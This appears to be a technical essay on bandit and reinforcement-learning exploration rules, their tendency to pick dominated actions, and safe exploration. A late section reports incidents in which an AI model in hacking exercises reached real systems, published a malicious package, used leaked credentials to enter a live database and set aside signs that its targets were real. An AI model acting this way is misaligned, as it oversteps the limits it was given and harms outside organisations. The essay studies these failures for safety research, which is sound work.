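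A third approach is to use a Gittins index where possible and make it easy to compute. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies this to choosing a language model configuration, meaning a combination of model, prompt and settings. Testing every configuration on every question of a benchmark is expensive, and some models cost more per question than others. The paper's system, GittinsEval, tests one batch of questions at a time. A configuration's index is the lowest guaranteed score from an alternative at which testing the configuration on another batch is no longer worth the price, much as in the Pandora's box puzzle.

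Xie and colleagues model average scores as normally distributed, with a fixed noise level. A configuration's index is then its estimated score plus an adjustment that depends on how many batches the configuration has completed but not on its score. They can calculate all the adjustments in advance and look them up during testing, which removes much of the usual objection that Gittins indices take too long to compute.

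In tests on stored benchmark results, GittinsEval often found a configuration close to the best at 1–2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule typically ended the search at 1–10% of that cost. These results depend partly on settings that Xie and colleagues chose using the same benchmarks, and the stronger of their two versions also took its prior from the benchmark scores. On subjects with few questions, methods from Bayesian optimisation sometimes did better.

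The optimality guarantee is also narrower than the one for the classical bandit problem. It applies when the learner must finish testing a configuration before recommending it, but GittinsEval can recommend one after a few batches. When testing must be finished, choosing a configuration with a slightly lower estimated score and more evidence can be right, because less of its testing remains. The case against dominated actions assumes that pulling either arm takes the same resources and that the learner can drop either at any time.

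## Whether the error carries over to reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an action can also move the agent to a new situation, called a state. The agent may therefore need to take several actions to reach the information it needs.

### When information takes several steps to reach

In an earlier example, a learner had one arm known to succeed 40% of the time and an uncertain arm in state (1, 3). Trying the uncertain arm once lowered expected successes by 1/15 on that pull and raised them by 1/30 on each later pull. Suppose the agent must now spend one step opening a door before it can use the uncertain arm. Opening the door earns nothing and gives no evidence about the arm, so an agent that values information only one step ahead never opens it. Yet the agent loses only the 0.4 expected successes it would have earned in that step. Together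 with the trial, the expected loss is 7/15 of a success, which 14 later pulls make up.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) attributes this difference to the structure of the problem. The paper covers procedures that spend a limited resource, such as computing time, before giving one final answer. If the loss is the gap in value between the best option and the one chosen, the one-step value of a computation equals its KG value. Tuisov calls bandit problems flat because a pull changes the learner's beliefs but normally doesn't add new options. One-step rules can therefore work well in bandits, though they need not be optimal.

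By contrast, when a program searches a tree of chess moves, examining a position also uncovers the positions that can follow. Even if that step can't change the choice of move by itself, and so has no one-step value, it may still be worth taking because it lets the program examine those positions next.

Tuisov's analysis does not cover agents that earn rewards while they learn, so it applies to an agent's planning but not to its actions in the world. A dominated choice wastes some computing time during planning, but in the world it loses reward and may be irreversible.

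In the central example, a learner that pulls arm 2 by mistake loses at most 1/6 of a success, because it can pull arm 1 on the next step. If the choice of arm were permanent, the learner would lose 1/12 of a success on every pull, which adds up to 5/6 at γ = 0.9.

In reinforcement learning, choosing an action with a lower mean and more evidence than another is also not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors. The first has the higher estimated value, and the robot has used it less. The second leads past the only door to an unexplored room. Taking the second may be right, because its evidence count doesn't include what the robot could learn in the room. The same problem arises in bandits with correlated arms.

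### Bayesian Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard way for an agent to learn without a model of its surroundings. It stores a number, Q, for each action in each state. Q is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then behaves as well as it can. Ordinary Q-learning keeps no record of how uncertain these numbers are. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaced each number with a probability distribution.

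Their agent works out how much the expected value of its best option would rise, on average, if it learned the true value of one action in its present state. This is the value of perfect information (VPI), and the agent takes the action with the highest

expected Q + VPI.

The KG value measures the same rise after only one more result. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that VPI is therefore optimistic and suggest that a later version might scale it down.

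The optimism helps with yes/no rewards, because VPI doesn't drop to zero when a single result is too weak to change the choice. When the arm in state (1, 3) is beside one known to succeed 60% of the time, its KG value is zero, but its VPI is 0.021, the figure given earlier for unlimited observations. In the central example, VPI is 0.057 for arm 1 and 0.049 for arm 2, so a rule based on VPI ranks the two arms correctly however heavily it weights information.

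Distant uncertainty can affect the agent's present choice through the way it updates its beliefs. After an action, the agent sees the reward and the next state but not the later rewards, so it must estimate them from its beliefs about the next state. Dearden and colleagues tried two methods. Moment updating is quick, but it treats the expected later reward almost as if the agent had observed it, so the agent becomes confident too fast and can settle on a poor strategy. Mixture updating works out what the agent would believe after each possible later reward and averages the results. This is more cautious but needs numerical integration.

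They tested the rules on three small simulated problems, with ten runs of each. In a maze with 264 states, the agent had to collect flags before reaching a goal. Over the first 20,000 steps, VPI earned an average of 818 with mixture updating and 403 with moment updating. The best competing method, IEQL+, earned 269. It adds a bonus based on confidence intervals and passes that bonus back from later states to earlier ones.

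VPI also did best on a problem with two loops of states, where the agent could easily settle for the less rewarding loop. But on a chain of states with a tempting small reward near the start, IEQL+ earned 2,344 over the first 1,000 steps and the better VPI version earned 1,875. The paper's introduction calls VPI "uniformly the best approach", but the results in its table contradict this.

Dearden and colleagues can't guarantee that a VPI agent eventually finds the best strategy, because it may stop trying some actions. They suggest adding randomness to prevent this. Later researchers looked for other remedies. Dearden, Friedman and Andre, in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, extended VPI to agents that learn where their actions lead. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* improves on one-step VPI by simulating several steps ahead, using the agent's current beliefs to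 decide which actions to simulate. *Bayesian Exploration for Approximate Dynamic Programming* addresses large planning problems in areas such as transport and energy, and proves that its value-of-information rule explores the possible states systematically.

### Counting the information once or many times

Bayesian Q-learning adds VPI to the expected Q-value once, which corresponds to a horizon multiplier H of 1. KG can't pick a dominated arm over the arm that dominates it when H is 1 or less, and a similar argument applies to Bayesian Q-learning.

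Suppose action 1 has the higher expected Q, and let d be the gap between the two expected values. Write X₁ and X₂ for the true values that the agent is uncertain about, and m₂ for the expected value of action 2. With only two actions, the scores simplify to

Action 1: E[max(X₁, m₂)]

Action 2: E[max(X₂ − d, m₂)].

Subtracting d can only lower the second score, so action 1 scores at least as high as long as the agent would do at least as well with X₁ as with X₂ no matter which alternative it could fall back on. Adding more actions doesn't change this conclusion.

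In the bandit problems that Edwards and colleagues studied, an arm with a higher mean and less evidence always meets this condition. Long-run values may not, because their uncertainty depends on more than the number of trials. Suppose an agent has tried action 1 four times, with an average return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 between returns. It has tried action 2 25 times, with an average of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 0.5 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. With normally distributed beliefs, the scores are

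Action 1: 10 + 0.06 = 10.06

Action 2: 9.6 + 0.61 = 10.21.

The agent picks action 2, which has the lower mean and more evidence. This need not be an error, since the agent knows less about action 2 despite the extra evidence. But when some actions have much noisier consequences than others, the evidence count is a poor guide to how much the agent knows about each.

Evidence about long-run values can also go out of date. When an agent tries an action, it estimates the later rewards from its current beliefs about the states that follow. If it then revises those beliefs, the old trials are weaker evidence than the same number of recent ones. The values also depend on one another, because the value of an action includes the value of the states it leads to. Dearden and colleagues treat them as independent, although they say this assumption is likely to be false.

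In 2014, Yahyaa and Manderick, in *Online Knowledge Gradient Exploration in an Unknown Environment*, applied the online KG formula to Q-values. Their score for an action is

Q + γ/(1 − γ) × s[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where s is the standard error of the action's estimated Q, and z is the gap between that estimate and the best alternative, measured in standard errors. As before, φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. The information term does have a horizon multiplier, which equals 9 at the discount factor of 0.9 used in their experiments.

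KG with normal rewards also uses the term in square brackets, but multiplies it by the amount one more observation is likely to move the estimate. Yahyaa and Manderick multiply it by the whole standard error, as if one trial would reveal the true value. With normal rewards of known variance, this makes the spread too large by a factor of √(n + 1), which is five after 24 trials. Their information term is therefore closer to VPI than to the KG value.

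With a multiplier of 9, the H ≤ 1 argument no longer protects against the error. Normal beliefs still protect against it if returns are equally noisy for every action. With two actions, the gap is the same for both, so the action with less evidence has the larger standard error and gets the larger bonus. If the noise differs between actions, the multiplier exaggerates the effect. In the example with means of 10 and 9.6, the scores become 10.5 and 15.1.

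Finding a better action in a state helps only on later visits to that state, so the multiplier H should be the discounted number of those visits. If the agent returns every k steps, H should be γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ).

| Steps between visits | H at γ = 0.9 | H at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.58 |

A bandit learner faces the same choice at every step, so the factor γ/(1 − γ) is correct for it. For an agent that passes through a state every ten steps at γ = 0.9, the same formula overstates the value of information by a factor of about 17. Adding the information term once overstates it less for that agent, but understates it for choices an agent faces constantly. For example, when the choice is between the arm in state (1, 3) and the known 60% arm, adding VPI once gives the uncertain arm a score of only 0.355, compared with 0.6 for the known arm, so the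 agent never tries it.

Yahyaa and Manderick compared two ways of estimating Q on three chains of states and two grid mazes, the larger with 400 states. They used KG to explore in both cases. The version that selected its own features usually learned a good strategy faster. This result is evidence about estimating values and gives little information about exploring, so the experiments don't show which multiplier works better.

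### How other exploration rules treat dominated actions

Many agents explore by much simpler rules. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Softmax (Boltzmann) exploration gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, and a temperature setting controls how steeply. Neither rule accounts for how much evidence the agent has, so an agent using either one can take dominated actions by chance.

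Upper-confidence rules add a bonus to each estimated value and take the action with the highest total. In the best-known version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number of trials of that action. A dominating action has the higher estimate and the larger bonus, so the rule never picks a dominated one. This guarantee holds for bonuses that depend only on the evidence count and shrink as it grows. Some versions also use the observed variance of the rewards, so they can favour a well-tested but noisy action.

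The table shows how often each rule picks arm 2 in the central example, where arm 1 is in state (1, 3) and arm 2 in state (1, 4).

| Rule | Chance of picking the dominated arm |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 30% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% |
| Upper confidence, bonus √(2 ln t / n) | 0 |
| VPI added once | 0 |
| KG, at least seven undiscounted pulls left | 100% |

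KG is the only rule here that picks the dominated arm every time, although it is one of the few designed to calculate the value of information. The random rules will eventually pick arm 1 if the same choice keeps recurring.

A rule can avoid dominated actions and still perform poorly. A greedy agent avoids them but may never discover the best action. An upper-confidence agent that puts untried actions first will try a new one on every step if there are at least as many actions as steps.

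Another weakness of Thompson sampling is that it chooses actions according to their probability of being best, without accounting for how much better they might be. Dearden and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of actions. In each pair, the second action has a 60% chance of being better than the first, but in one pair it could be better by much more. Thompson sampling explores equally in both cases.

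Rewarding an agent for information itself has a similar drawback. Tuisov proves that choosing the most informative observation can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value. For example, suppose an agent has to guess the result of a fair coin toss and whether a machine has a fault, which has a 10% chance. A wrong guess loses 0.01 for the coin and 1 for the machine. Looking at the coin gives one bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Inspecting the machine gives only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, which is 20 times as much.

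### Delightful exploration

According to *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026), large systems default to ε-greedy when they have too many actions to test within their budget. The method is easy to add to an existing system and limits how often the agent departs from its usual behaviour. But it picks those departures at random, so it often chooses actions that have almost no chance of being better.

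Osband still lets the agent occasionally depart from its usual policy, but only to take actions whose "prospective delight" reaches a set threshold. Prospective delight is an action's expected improvement multiplied by its surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the usual policy is to choose it. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the action's true value would exceed the current best estimate, counting zero when it falls short. For any action other than the current favourite, this equals its value of perfect information (VPI).

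If the usual policy is greedy, every action except the one it picks has the maximum surprisal, which is 10 in the experiments. With a price of 0.1, such an action needs an expected improvement of at least 0.01. An untried yes/no arm with a uniform prior has an expected improvement of (1 − v)²/2, where v is the best current mean. This falls below 0.01 once v is above about 0.86, so the agent stops trying new arms, however many are left.

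For independent arms, Osband proves that expected improvement is never smaller than the KG value, because one more observation can't be worth more, on average, than knowing the arm's true value. An arm that fails the test therefore has a KG value below 0.01. But an arm with a KG value of zero can still pass. For example, the arm in state (1, 3) beside a known 60% arm has an expected improvement of 0.021, so Osband's rule can try it, while KG never does.

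Osband compared the method with Thompson sampling and with an ε-greedy rule that explored less over time. In the first tests, the arms had success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each run lasted 1,000 pulls. With ten arms, the method did about as well as Thompson sampling. As the number of arms rose to 1,000, its regret stayed almost flat while that of the other two rules grew. Thompson sampling does poorly with many arms because the highest of 1,000 random draws from uniform priors averages 0.999, so the draw for some untried arm nearly always exceeds the draw for an arm that has already done well.

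The same settings also worked in problems where arms shared features, so that one pull gave evidence about many arms. Osband then tried DeepSea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. With 50 two-way choices there are about 10¹⁵ sequences, so random exploration has almost no chance of finding the right one. Expected improvement was too hard to calculate exactly for this test, so Osband replaced it with a simpler estimate. The new rule matched or beat a version of Thompson sampling designed for such problems.

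These results are for problems too large to explore fully, and the comparison did not include KG or the Gittins index. A fixed price also makes the agent stop at a good enough arm, even though an improvement of 0.01 per pull adds up to ten successes over 1,000 pulls. In a simplified model where one trial reveals an arm's true value, Osband derives a price that falls as the horizon grows. At 1,000 pulls the price would be 0.005 instead of 0.1, and the agent would keep looking until it found an arm with a value of about 0.97. Osband gives no general bound on the regret of the version with a greedy policy, and notes that this version could stop exploring too early under less favourable priors.

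The rule also takes dominated actions. With uniform priors, the central example arises after one failure on arm 1 and two on arm 2. Arm 1 is then the favourite and its surprisal is zero, so an exploratory step can't choose it. Arm 2 has an expected improvement of 0.049 and easily qualifies. Under Osband's schedule, the chance of an exploratory step after t pulls is 100/(100 + t), which is 97% after three pulls, so the agent will almost certainly pull the dominated arm.

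This differs from KG's mistake, which comes from comparing the two arms by different kinds of news. Osband's rule doesn't compare them at all on an exploratory step, on the assumption that trying the favourite isn't exploring. That assumption is usually reasonable, because the favourite tends to have the most evidence, but it fails when the favourite is the arm the agent knows least about. The loss is probably small in the tests with many arms, where the agent soon has far more evidence about one successful arm than about the rest.

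### Testing an agent whose rule is unknown

A language-model agent that chooses between tools usually has no explicit score of this kind. Its choice depends on its training, instructions and the record of earlier attempts in its context. The theorem about KG therefore doesn't show that such an agent will make the error, but its choices could reveal whether it does.

An agent faces a bandit problem if it does a series of separate tasks, picks one tool for each, and learns only whether the task succeeded, even if every task takes many steps. A tester can reproduce the central example by telling the agent that tool A failed in its only attempt and tool B failed in both of its attempts, that every success rate was equally likely at the start, and that the tools are unrelated. The tester can then change the number of tasks left and repeat each version many times.

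- A greedy agent always picks A.
- An ε-greedy agent picks B at the same low rate for any number of tasks.
- An agent that behaves like Thompson sampling picks B 40% of the time, again for any number of tasks.
- An agent that behaves like KG picks A when five or fewer tasks are left and B when seven or more are left. With six left, the scores are equal.

If the agent preferred B only when many tasks remained, that would suggest KG's error, since random choices wouldn't depend on the horizon. Adding a third tool known to succeed 30% of the time would provide a further check, because it would make KG switch back to A at every horizon, as in the earlier example with a third arm.

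## When a dominated action is also a dangerous one

An agent that tries a tool in a live environment can delete files, mislead a customer or damage a machine. Whether the knowledge gradient's error makes such accidents more likely depends first on whether the reward signal records them. Unmodelled harm is damage an action can do that the reward signal does not record.

### When the reward records the harm

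Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes, and a trip counts as a success unless the robot has an accident. If accidents are rare, both posterior means are close to 1. With yes/no rewards, KG can pick a dominated arm only if the two means add up to less than 1, so it cannot pick a dominated route here.

KG can still neglect a route that may be safer. Say route 1 is in state (9, 10), with a mean of 0.9, and route 2 is in state (4, 5), with a mean of 0.8. No single trip could change which route has the higher mean, because an accident on route 1 would lower its mean only to 0.82, and a safe trip on route 2 would raise its mean only to 0.83. Both KG values are therefore zero, so the robot takes route 1 however many trips remain, and it keeps taking it as long as it has no accident. Yet under the robot's own beliefs, route 2 has a 4 in 13 chance, or about 31%, of being safer.

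Route 1 is the right choice in this state, even though KG undervalues route 2. If both routes start in state (4, 5), either is optimal. Five safe trips on route 1 then bring it to (9, 10), and it remains optimal throughout by the stay-on-a-winner rule. KG also responds sensibly to an accident: after one on route 1, it switches to route 2 if H is above 6.

The zero causes harm when the robot has nothing left to learn about route 1. Suppose the robot knows that exactly 90% of trips on route 1 are safe. KG then never takes route 2, although there is a 34% chance that route 2 is safer. Twenty trial trips on route 2 would cause two more accidents on average than twenty trips on route 1. The robot would then switch to route 2 permanently if it had at most one accident during the trial, which has a probability of about 31%. Over 1,000 trips, this plan lowers the expected number of accidents from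 100 to about 89, so keeping to the familiar route is less safe even though it looks cautious.

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) suggests detecting such cases by calculating the value of two observations as well as one. If the value rises, a single observation gives "very little guidance". That check would miss the problem here, because even five observations of route 2 are worth nothing; its mean would pass 0.9 only after six safe trips in a row. Expected improvement, the measure Osband uses, does detect the problem, because its value for route 2 is 0.018, above the threshold of 0.01 in Osband's experiments.

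These examples treat an accident like any other failure. Giving serious accidents a much larger penalty counteracts KG's error, even when success is rare. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of success, with a reward of 1, and a 1% chance of an accident, with a reward of −100, and otherwise gives a reward of 0. Its average reward is −0.95, and 99% of its results are better than that. By the earlier rough calculation, the error occurs only when most results are below average.

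The penalty helps only if the learner's estimates allow for accidents before it has observed any. At a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 pulls include no accident. A learner that started out treating accidents as impossible would then have no evidence to the contrary.

### When the reward leaves the harm out

KG's error is easiest to produce when success is rare, and Edwards and colleagues point out that low success rates are common in direct mail and web advertising. An advertising experiment may well record who clicks but not who is misled. KG can therefore be prone to choosing dominated actions in the same experiments that leave harm unmodelled.

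In the central example, arm 1 starts in state (1, 3) and arm 2 in state (1, 4), with H at 9. If every pull fails, six of KG's first ten pulls go to arm 2. All six are dominated actions, but the Gittins rule would also pull arm 2 four or five times. It starts with arm 1, and the failure puts both arms in state (1, 4). From then on it evens out the pulls, because each failure makes the arm just pulled a worse choice. After nine pulls it has used arm 1 five times and arm 2 four times, and the tenth pull is a tie. By this rough count, KG's extra exposure is one or two pulls of arm 2.

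Now assume that each pull of arm 2 has a 2% chance of causing an unrecorded accident, and that arm 1 is harmless. The 2% is only an illustration.

| Rule | Pulls of arm 2 | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG | 6 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| Gittins, tie goes to arm 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| Gittins, tie goes to arm 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 7.8% |

KG's error raises the chance of an accident by about two to four percentage points. These figures are for a run of ten failures, which has a probability of only 1/9 under KG, and a success would change the later choices.

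The figures also depend on which arm is dangerous. If both arms have the same 2% hazard, the two rules carry the same risk because each makes ten pulls. If only arm 1 is dangerous, KG is safer because it pulls arm 1 four times instead of five or six. A dominated pull replaces another pull, so it adds risk only to the extent that the dominated arm is more hazardous than the arm it replaces.

The earlier example with two arms in state (1, 5) and γ = 0.98 shows the same thing. If every pull fails, KG pulls one arm four times before trying the other, while the Gittins rule pulls each arm twice in the first four pulls. If one arm is dangerous and KG picks its first arm at random, those four pulls include the dangerous arm either four times or not at all. The average is two, the same as under the Gittins rule.

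A dominated action offers neither a higher expected reward nor more to learn, so if arm 2 is also more dangerous, nothing justifies the extra risk.

### Why avoiding dominated actions is not enough

A learner that used the Gittins index would avoid those one or two extra pulls. But Yu proved that when two arms have equal means, the index ranks the less familiar arm at least as high as the other. This can lead the learner towards danger when the reward omits some harm.

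An arm's record contains evidence about accidents as well as rewards. Suppose a designer's initial belief about any new tool is equivalent to seeing one accident in 50 uses, a hazard of 2%. After 450 uses of one tool without an accident, its estimated hazard falls to 1 in 500, or 0.2%. If a new tool has the same expected success rate, the Gittins rule ranks the new tool higher, even though its estimated hazard is ten times as high.

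Using the old tool counts as a dominated action if the new one's expected success rate is slightly higher. Under the definition, a large evidence count is only a sign that little is left to learn. For someone worried about unmodelled harm, it is also a sign that the tool has a long record without accidents, so the dominated action may be the better choice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as dangerous because the agent doesn't understand the consequences of the actions it tries. It adds that exploring by a coherent plan could do more harm than acting at random, because the agent may consistently follow a bad plan. The Gittins index can have this effect. Each recorded success raises an arm's index, so a learner will keep using a tool that works well even if it also does damage that isn't recorded.

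According to the survey, it is also doubtful that designers of complex systems can anticipate every possible catastrophe and rule each one out by hand. Adding penalties to the reward has the same limitation, because designers can penalise only the harms they think of.

### When some mistakes are permanent

The Gittins index assumes that every arm remains available after every pull. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the learner has a safe arm with a known success rate of p, and each pull of a new arm has a probability h of ending all future rewards. Even if the new arm always succeeded, using it would be worthwhile only if

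h < (1/p − 1)/H.

With a safe arm that succeeds 60% of the time, the hazard limit is 7.4% at γ = 0.9, where H is 9. At γ = 0.99, where H is 99, the limit is 0.67%, so a 2% hazard would rule out even a perfect arm. A longer future makes information more valuable because the learner can use it more often, but it also gives the learner more to lose from an irreversible mistake. A rule that leaves out the hazard accounts only for the increased value of information.

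Learning theory usually assumes that such hazards do not exist. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and argues that learning by trial and error works only where catastrophe is impossible.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what can happen without that assumption. The paper considers an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and might be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is weak in that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, since no other behaviour would do better there.

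The theorem also assumes that there is no way to secure near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. Then, with probability 1, any event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. Inaccessible means, roughly, that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

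The proof relies on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 99 times and never tries it again, though it keeps having the chance. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give maximal reward forever after the hundredth attempt. In that environment the agent would miss the best possible future, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every possible environment must therefore make the hundredth attempt, and for the same reason it can never stop trying.

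If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

Inq, an earlier agent by the same three researchers, meets the strong standard. BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling for general environments meet a weaker one, which requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the weaker standard. They note that all three agents will end up destroyed or incapacitated even if near-maximal reward is available.

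KG and the Gittins index fall outside these theorems because both can stop trying an arm for good. For KG this is usually a fault, but stopping may be reasonable where exploring can be fatal. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an ideal Bayesian agent that stops. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks it equally likely that this time will come and that it never will. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again has an expected value of at most 0.46, so it keeps to the first action. The agent stops because exploring no longer raises its expected value, and it would stop even if exploring were harmless.

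### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem puts no bound on when an accident must happen, so an agent could satisfy it by working without one for longer than anyone will use it. The result also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including ones that reward the hundredth jump off a cliff. A designer who can rule out such environments in advance can drop that requirement, but this takes prior knowledge that the agent cannot safely gather for itself. Cohen and colleagues chose the general setting because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which no small, fully observable model describes.

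"Incapacitated" also covers very different outcomes. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent unable to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. That is plausible for self-destruction, but the theorem applies to any event, such as the agent erasing a customer's database. If an operator withdraws the agent's permission to delete records, that event becomes inaccessible, but the agent may still be able to do nearly all of its work.

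Another response is to give up asymptotic optimality and aim for a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an existing system that its designers trust. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. When it keeps control, it does whatever it currently expects to earn the most reward. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

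An experiment tested the idea in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, and it let the mentor act on about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, since the other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps. Still, the experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task.

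Mentee's guarantee covers its exploration and its reward, but not its overall safety. It can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen. The mentor also has to avoid the relevant dangers, including those nobody has identified.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses unfamiliarity as the signal to ask for help. Its algorithm finds the action an ordinary learning method would take next, then searches its records for the most similar situation paired with the same action. It takes the action if the match is close enough and asks for help otherwise. The match must be within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is 0.01 in one dimension and 0.1 in three. The Gittins index, by contrast, gives unfamiliar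 options a bonus.

### Harm in live systems in 2026

Recent incidents give some indication of whether misjudged exploration is what makes AI agents dangerous in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. It added a fourth case in a longer assessment published in September.

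All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its target through a malicious software package. It spent most of the run trying to register an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

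Anthropic attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

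An agent that overvalued information would probably have moved between uncertain options to see how they turned out, and done so less as the end of the task approached. Mythos 5 mostly kept to one plan. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

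Mythos 5 also seems to have sought too little information about an important question, whether the systems it had reached were real. It never tested this systematically. In five places in its written reasoning, it set the question aside because the next step would work either way, although none of these steps was itself harmful.

The definition of the value of information suggests how a reward that omits harm could produce such indifference. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of capturing a flag worth 1, whether or not the target is real, and there is a 5% chance that it is real. Mythos 5 gave that figure in one follow-up exchange, and lowered it when asked why it was proceeding. If only the flag counts, checking the target first has no value, because the agent would attack whatever it found. If attacking a real system also costs 4, the attack is worth

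0.3 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.1

without a check. With one, the agent can attack only simulated targets, which is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The check is then worth 0.185. A learner using the Gittins index would also see no value in checking if its reward counted only flags, so repairing KG would make no difference.

This calculation is an analogy, since nobody has shown that Mythos 5 chooses actions this way. The analogy also fits the evidence imperfectly. In the replays, adding signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not clearly change its actions. Only telling it unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. More information would not necessarily have helped, since another model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and still reached the wrong conclusion.

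Anthropic found no single root cause in the training of its models. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything behind its actions, and that replays cannot fully reproduce the original conditions. Its assessment does not cover a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

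In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. Anthropic believes the four original incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been disconnected from the internet as intended.

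## Methods that confine exploration to actions shown to be safe

In research on safe exploration, the agent first determines which actions are allowed and then chooses among them, so it never chooses a forbidden action, regardless of its score. KG has no such first step. It combines everything into one score for each action, so it can choose a harmful action if the expected reward or information is high enough.

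*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated the problem in 2016 with a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping the floor but shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. One of the paper's suggestions, bounded exploration, is to let an agent experiment freely wherever it could recover from even its worst action. For example, a quadcopter could experiment far above the ground, where there is time to rescue it if something goes wrong.

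Designers usually know only a small safe region, and an agent that never leaves it may learn little that is useful. Later methods therefore start the agent in that region and use the evidence it collects there to enlarge the region.

### Growing a safe set

Many of these methods build on SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding the best setting of a process when testing a bad setting does harm. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and applied it to movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation therapy.

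SafeOpt calculates a confidence interval for the unknown safety value of each setting. A setting joins the certified-safe set only if the lower end of its interval is above a threshold. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain setting among the certified ones that might be the best and the "expanders", whose results might add new settings to the set.

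In the original version, safety meant that the quantity being optimised never fell below the threshold. Later versions measure safety separately, which is necessary when the reward doesn't reflect the harm.

SafeOpt can jump straight to any setting certified as safe, but a robot has to travel to reach one. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) adapt SafeOpt's approach to agents that move, using a method called CoLSAFE-MDP.

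Suppose a rover explores a grid of cells. Each cell has an unknown safety value, and the rover must visit only cells where that value is at least h. The rover knows where each move leads, and it starts in a set of cells known to be safe. Every visit gives it a noisy measurement of the cell's safety and reward. It estimates a cell's safety by averaging the measurements from that cell and its neighbours, and the confidence interval around the estimate narrows as it takes more measurements.

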